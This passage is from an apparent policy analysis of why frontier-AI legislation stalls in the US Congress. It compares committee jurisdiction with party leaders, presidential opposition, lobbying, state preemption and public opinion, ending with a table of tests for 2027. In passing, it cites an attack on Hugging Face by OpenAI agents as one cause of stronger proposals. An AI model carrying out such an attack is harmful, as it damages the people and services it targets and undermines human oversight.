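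Republicans closed the select committee when they took over the House in January 2011. Its senior Republican, James Sensenbrenner, had wanted to keep it to investigate the Obama administration's climate policies. Democrats created another climate committee in 2019, this time without subpoena power, and Republicans let it lapse in 2023. A select committee identified with one party may last only as long as that party's majority. This is a particular problem for Hickenlooper's plan to use a select committee to build trust in Democrats.

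### A single home, and its dangers

A single committee could help most with risks that no existing committee treats as a priority. Loss-of-control risk is one example, since the committees that can claim jurisdiction over it all have older and more urgent business. A permanent committee on frontier AI would keep working on the subject between incidents, and its members would have a reason to learn the technical details. It could also combine testing, reporting and shutdown rules in one bill.

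A single AI committee would give AI companies a smaller group of legislators to win over. Environmental groups made the same objection to a combined energy and environment committee in 1974, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy gave them some reason to worry. Senators who are enthusiastic about AI or represent states with large AI companies would probably be eager to join. Reserving seats for members of other committees and restoring something like the eight-year limit on members' service could reduce this danger, though the committee would lose some expertise.

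A chair with exclusive jurisdiction over AI could also block every serious version of a bill. Sponsors can currently draft a testing requirement to suit any of several committees. With only one committee available, a chair who preferred light regulation would be harder to bypass. Sponsors would lose less than the number of alternative committees suggests, because House and Senate leaders can decline to schedule a floor vote on a bill from any of them.

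The Intelligence Committee is the best model of the three because it could write laws without sole jurisdiction over every related subject. A similar AI committee would handle the testing and control of frontier models, while Banking kept chip exports, Judiciary kept copyright and Commerce kept children's chatbots. Any of its bills that affected those subjects would go to the other committees for 30 days. Fewer chairs would have a reason to oppose this committee than one with authority over everything on Gallego's list.

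Commerce would still lose the subject it has done most to claim, and Cantwell would have little reason to agree. An investigative panel or an agreement among the chairs is therefore much more likely in 2027 than a committee that can write its own bills. An investigation can lead to a stronger committee, as the Church committee's did, but Church had uncovered abuses that shocked senators in both parties, and the older committees had plainly failed to stop them.

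## How much committee competition explains, against other causes

Creating an AI committee would help only if the present arrangement of committees keeps AI bills from becoming law. This could happen because no committee treats a risk as its responsibility, or because several committees each control part of it and block one another. Either way, bills on a harm that clearly belongs to one committee in each chamber should be more likely to become law than bills on a harm that doesn't.

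Clear committee jurisdiction is not enough to get an AI risk regulated. The rules of both chambers explicitly assign copyright and federal elections to committees, and the commerce committees have handled children's online privacy since 1998. Yet of the AI harms that fell to an existing committee, only sexual deepfakes led to a law. Having a single responsible committee may not be necessary either, since the House sent Carter's energy plan to five committees and the homeland security bill to 12, and passed each in under 100 days.

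### Party leaders and the floor

Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, in *Legislative Leviathan* (1993) and *Setting the Agenda* (2005), compare the House majority party to a cartel. Its members share a reputation with voters, so they let their leaders block floor votes on bills that would divide the party. In this view, committee chairs work for the party, and a chair who holds up a bill is usually doing what the party wants.

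In 1995, House Republicans made their committee chairs more dependent on the party by passing over senior members for several posts, limiting chairs to six years and cutting committee staff by about a third. Evans explains that members of a divided majority refuse to give leaders much control because the leaders might use it against them.

If congressional leaders decide which bills get a vote, committee approval should matter little when they don't want one, and they should be able to pass a bill they want without committee approval. Both have happened, and committee competition predicts neither. In 2024, committees in both chambers approved the AI Safety Institute bills, but neither chamber voted on them. In October 2001, the House passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, a day after its introduction and without a committee report.

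The FRONTIER Act is weaker evidence for party control than it looks, because Guthrie, Scalise and Johnson all seemed content to wait. The act would have stalled whether the chair or the leaders had the final say. A better test would be an AI bill on which a chair and the leaders openly disagreed, but there has not been a clear case. Evans notes that most important decisions still happen in committee, even in a polarized Congress. That is compatible with party control if committees write the text and leaders decide whether it gets a vote.

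### The president's signature

President Trump "has repeatedly dismissed calls to write mandatory rules" for AI, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). His opposition matters even without a veto, because a committee chair has little reason to spend weeks on a bill the president will not sign. If presidential opposition is the main obstacle, whether a bill passes should depend mostly on his preferences, whichever committee handles it.

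White House support only partly explains which AI bills pass. The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed with the first lady's support, while the frontier bills of 2026 had no such support and did not pass. But in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, Congress failed to write his administration's own AI Safety Institute into law. Trump wanted Congress to override state AI laws in 2025, but could not get this into either the budget bill or the defense bill.

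His opposition will matter more in 2027, when Democrats control which bills reach him. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. With 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They would need only four Republican senators to end a filibuster, so a bill could pass Congress and still fall well short of the votes to override a veto.

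Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill, partly because he may blame his advisers for the election and partly because AI companies will probably tone down their opposition. Trump's views are also less predictable than his dislike of mandatory rules suggests. Roll Call reported in June that he planned to talk to AI companies about federal ownership stakes, soon after Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50% stake in each of the largest ones.

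### Lobbying and campaign money

The best evidence for corporate influence is the GAIN AI Act, a chip measure that negotiators dropped from the defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it. If companies decide what passes, bills that cost them little should pass and expensive ones should fail, even when a single committee has undisputed jurisdiction.

Corporate support is evidently not enough to get a bill passed, though corporate opposition may often be enough to stop one. Several large technology companies supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law. But companies also joined a 2024 appeal for the AI Safety Institute bills, and OpenAI, YouTube and the record industry support the NO FAKES Act. None of those other bills became law.

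AI companies also disagree with one another. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts $72.3 million spent in the 2026 campaign by AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. Groups favoring light regulation spent $27.9 million of it, and groups favoring safety rules or opposing the industry's influence spent $44.4 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the main network favoring light regulation. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit on the other side.

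Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less as a result, but Gage warns that in a wave year it is hard to separate the money's effect from the wave's. Most of the Republicans backed by the main safety network also lost. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million unspent, and members facing reelection in 2028 will know that.

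Election spending is a poor measure of lobbying because companies make many of their requests in private meetings. Committee power also helps lobbyists, because a company can stop a bill more easily if it only has to persuade one chair, as the opponents of Coble's database bill found when they went to Bliley.

### State law

Many Republicans wanted a federal AI law mainly because it would override state laws, and many Democrats would accept one only if it didn't. Scalise told reporters in June that he wanted to preempt "bad local policies," according to Roll Call. The AFL-CIO, the ACLU and Americans for Responsible Innovation all opposed the preemption in Obernolte and Trahan's draft. If this disagreement is the main obstacle, it should also divide members of the same committee, and giving one committee full control should not resolve it.

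The disagreement did appear inside Senate Commerce, where state law was one of the main disputes between Cruz and Cantwell in 2026. In the House, the FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption won over some safety advocates but gave Republicans less reason to support the bill.

Preemption of state law explains the 2026 negotiations over frontier AI better than committee rivalry does. It doesn't explain what happened in 2024, when the AI Safety Institute bills would have kept testing voluntary and didn't require a bargain over state law. The three proposals published after the 2026 election would all leave stronger state laws in place. That should make them easier for Democrats to support, but it removes the concession Republicans wanted most.

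### Victims the public can identify

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money for a named child's operation but hardly react to news that worse hospitals will cause a few more deaths. Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled later experiments on this tendency and found a real but small effect on giving. The effect may be larger in politics, because victims' parents can testify at hearings.

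This explanation predicts that a bill on a harm with known victims will get further than a bill on a harm without them, even if both have the same sponsor. Hawley introduced two AI bills about a month apart in 2025. Senate Judiciary approved his GUARD Act on chatbots 22 to 0, after hearing from bereaved parents. His bill on testing advanced models never got a committee vote. But Hawley's seat on Judiciary could explain the difference just as well as the victims could, because he had no seat on the committee that probably received the testing bill.

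Victims seem to help a bill more in committee votes than in final passage. Parents have told Congress about harm from social media for years, but the Kids Online Safety Act has still not become law.

Public fear of the extreme risks is also widespread. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Eighty-six percent supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. A lack of public approval does not explain Congress's failure to act, though approval may not be enough if voters care more about other subjects.

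### Disagreement about the remedy

The obvious remedy for a sexual deepfake is to take the image down and punish whoever posted it. But there is no agreed test for whether a future model will stay under control, so members who want to act on that risk hear conflicting advice, and a chair can reasonably ask for more time.

Expert disagreement is a poor explanation for which AI measures Congress passes. If it were the cause, Congress should be able to pass measures that experts mostly agree on and should avoid those they dispute. Several proposals on frontier AI would require developers to report serious incidents, which is one of the less disputed ideas, but Congress has not enacted it. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing new chip controls, even though experts have argued for years about whether such controls slow China's AI industry or encourage it to become self-sufficient.

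Disagreement among politicians may be a larger problem than competition among committees. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, describes lawmakers as "all over the map" even within their own parties. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, report that some Democrats support moratoriums and worker protections, while others prefer milder versions of both. Other Democrats would start with disclosure rules that some states already have, and still others want independent audits and tighter chip controls. Reorganizing the committees would not settle their disagreement about which problem to solve first.

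### California and New York

State legislatures also have committees, and two legislatures have passed frontier AI laws. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. In 2024 it passed the judiciary and appropriations committees of both houses, the Senate's Governmental Organization Committee, and the Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Both houses then passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

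Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, had supported the bill, while the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had opposed it. Newsom then asked Li and other experts for advice, and their 2025 report emphasized transparency. The legislature responded with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents but drops the earlier bill's shutdown requirement. Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

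SB 1047 passed through six committees in California's legislature, so shared jurisdiction does not always stop a frontier AI bill. The governor vetoed it, and a year later he signed a bill that required much less of companies. The California case has close parallels to presidential opposition and expert disagreement, but not to committee rivalry.

The comparison is far from perfect, because Democrats held about three-quarters of the seats in each house of California's legislature, which has no filibuster. State legislators also didn't have to consider export controls, the military or whether to preempt other states' laws. In Congress, each of those subjects brings in another committee or another reason to object. The state laws show only that committees can share a frontier AI bill without killing it when political conditions are much easier than in Congress.

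SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, won a House seat in November, according to Gage. He will be able to propose similar rules in Congress but will have almost no seniority. Zoe Lofgren, the likely chair of House Science, publicly opposed SB 1047 in 2024, so even a Democratic chair may not want a strong bill.

### Opinion changed and the rules did not

House and Senate rules kept the same subjects with the same committees while public concern about AI grew. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45 to 44 percent.

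Recent changes in public opinion are harder to detect. In Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 39 percent of respondents thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent a month earlier. The poll's margin of error was 3 points, so the increase could easily be chance. Opinion about the pace of AI was clearer, with 55 percent saying slower development would be good and 13 percent saying it would be bad. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) also reported little confidence in either party to manage the technology.

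Proposals in Congress became much stronger over roughly the same period. Cantwell, for example, proposed voluntary tests in 2024 and binding standards in 2026. The committees' written jurisdictions can't explain this change because they stayed the same. Public concern, the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, and improvements in the models are all plausible causes.

Accounts of the midterms disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the economy, health care and the Iran war led the list in Saad's *The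 Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026).

The exit poll combined AI with data centers, so it grouped voters angry about electricity bills with voters afraid of losing control of AI. Data centers probably account for much of the 56 percent. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and there has been no comparable vote on catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk has clearly become more important to the public, but there is little evidence that it decided elections.

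Concern about AI has also become more partisan. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. Democrats will need Republican senators to end a filibuster and many more Republicans to override a veto. If concern keeps growing mainly on the left, it could persuade Democratic chairs to act without making those Republican votes easier to get.

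### What January 2027 will test

On January 3 every committee chair will pass to the other party, as will the leadership posts that control the floor. The president and the filibuster will stay, and the House may well readopt Rule X, which sets committee jurisdictions, without reassigning any subject relevant to AI. If Congress then passes a strong frontier AI law, the written jurisdictions can't have been a decisive barrier. If it passes nothing, they will be only one possible cause, because the president and the filibuster will not have changed either.

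The place where a bill stops will therefore be more informative than the fact that it failed.

| What happens in 2027 or 2028 | Explanation it would favor |
| --- | --- |
| Committees report conflicting bills, or argue over referral, while leaders are asking for a law | Committee rivalry |
| No committee that receives frontier bills holds a markup, although leaders want one | Lack of a committee home, or reluctant chairs |
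| Committees approve a bill and leaders give it no floor time | Party control |
| The House passes a bill and Senate Republicans block it because it leaves state laws in place | Preemption |
| Both chambers pass a bill and the president vetoes it | Presidential opposition |
| Chairs drop costly duties after companies object, although public support has not fallen | Lobbying |
| Congress acts only after an incident, and only on the harm to its victims | Identifiable victims |
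| Democrats hold markups but can't agree on tests, liability or a pause | Disagreement about the remedy |

Some of these results would be hard to tell apart. If leaders privately ask a chair to delay a bill, the delay would look like the chair's own reluctance. A chair can also weaken a bill for good reasons just after a lobbyist has asked for the same change, which would look like the lobbyist's influence.

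Comparing bills within the new Congress would help separate committee rivalry from other causes, because the bills would face the same president and party leaders. Trahan plans one bill on independent testing and another on companies' liability for harm, according to AsiaOne. The testing bill would fall mostly under Energy and Commerce, while Judiciary would have a strong claim to the liability bill. If the testing bill advances and the liability bill stalls between the two committees, rivalry becomes a better explanation, although companies might also fight liability harder. But if the commerce committees produce a law on children's chatbots and none on frontier models, jurisdiction can't explain the difference, because they have a strong claim to both.

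Hashim predicted that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that her party can't wait until 2028. A Democratic insider was less optimistic, telling Irwin and colleagues, "There is no plan." House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026) also gives some reason for doubt, because Lofgren put ending the Trump administration's "politicization of science" first and mentioned AI rules briefly alongside quantum computing and fusion.

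The new Congress will also have more time, since a bill introduced in January 2027 will have almost two years to pass. The House received the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, a little over five months before it was due to lapse, with an election in between. Even the popular TAKE IT DOWN Act took eleven months from its first introduction to become law, so the FRONTIER Act's failure to pass in 2026 is weak evidence for any of these explanations.
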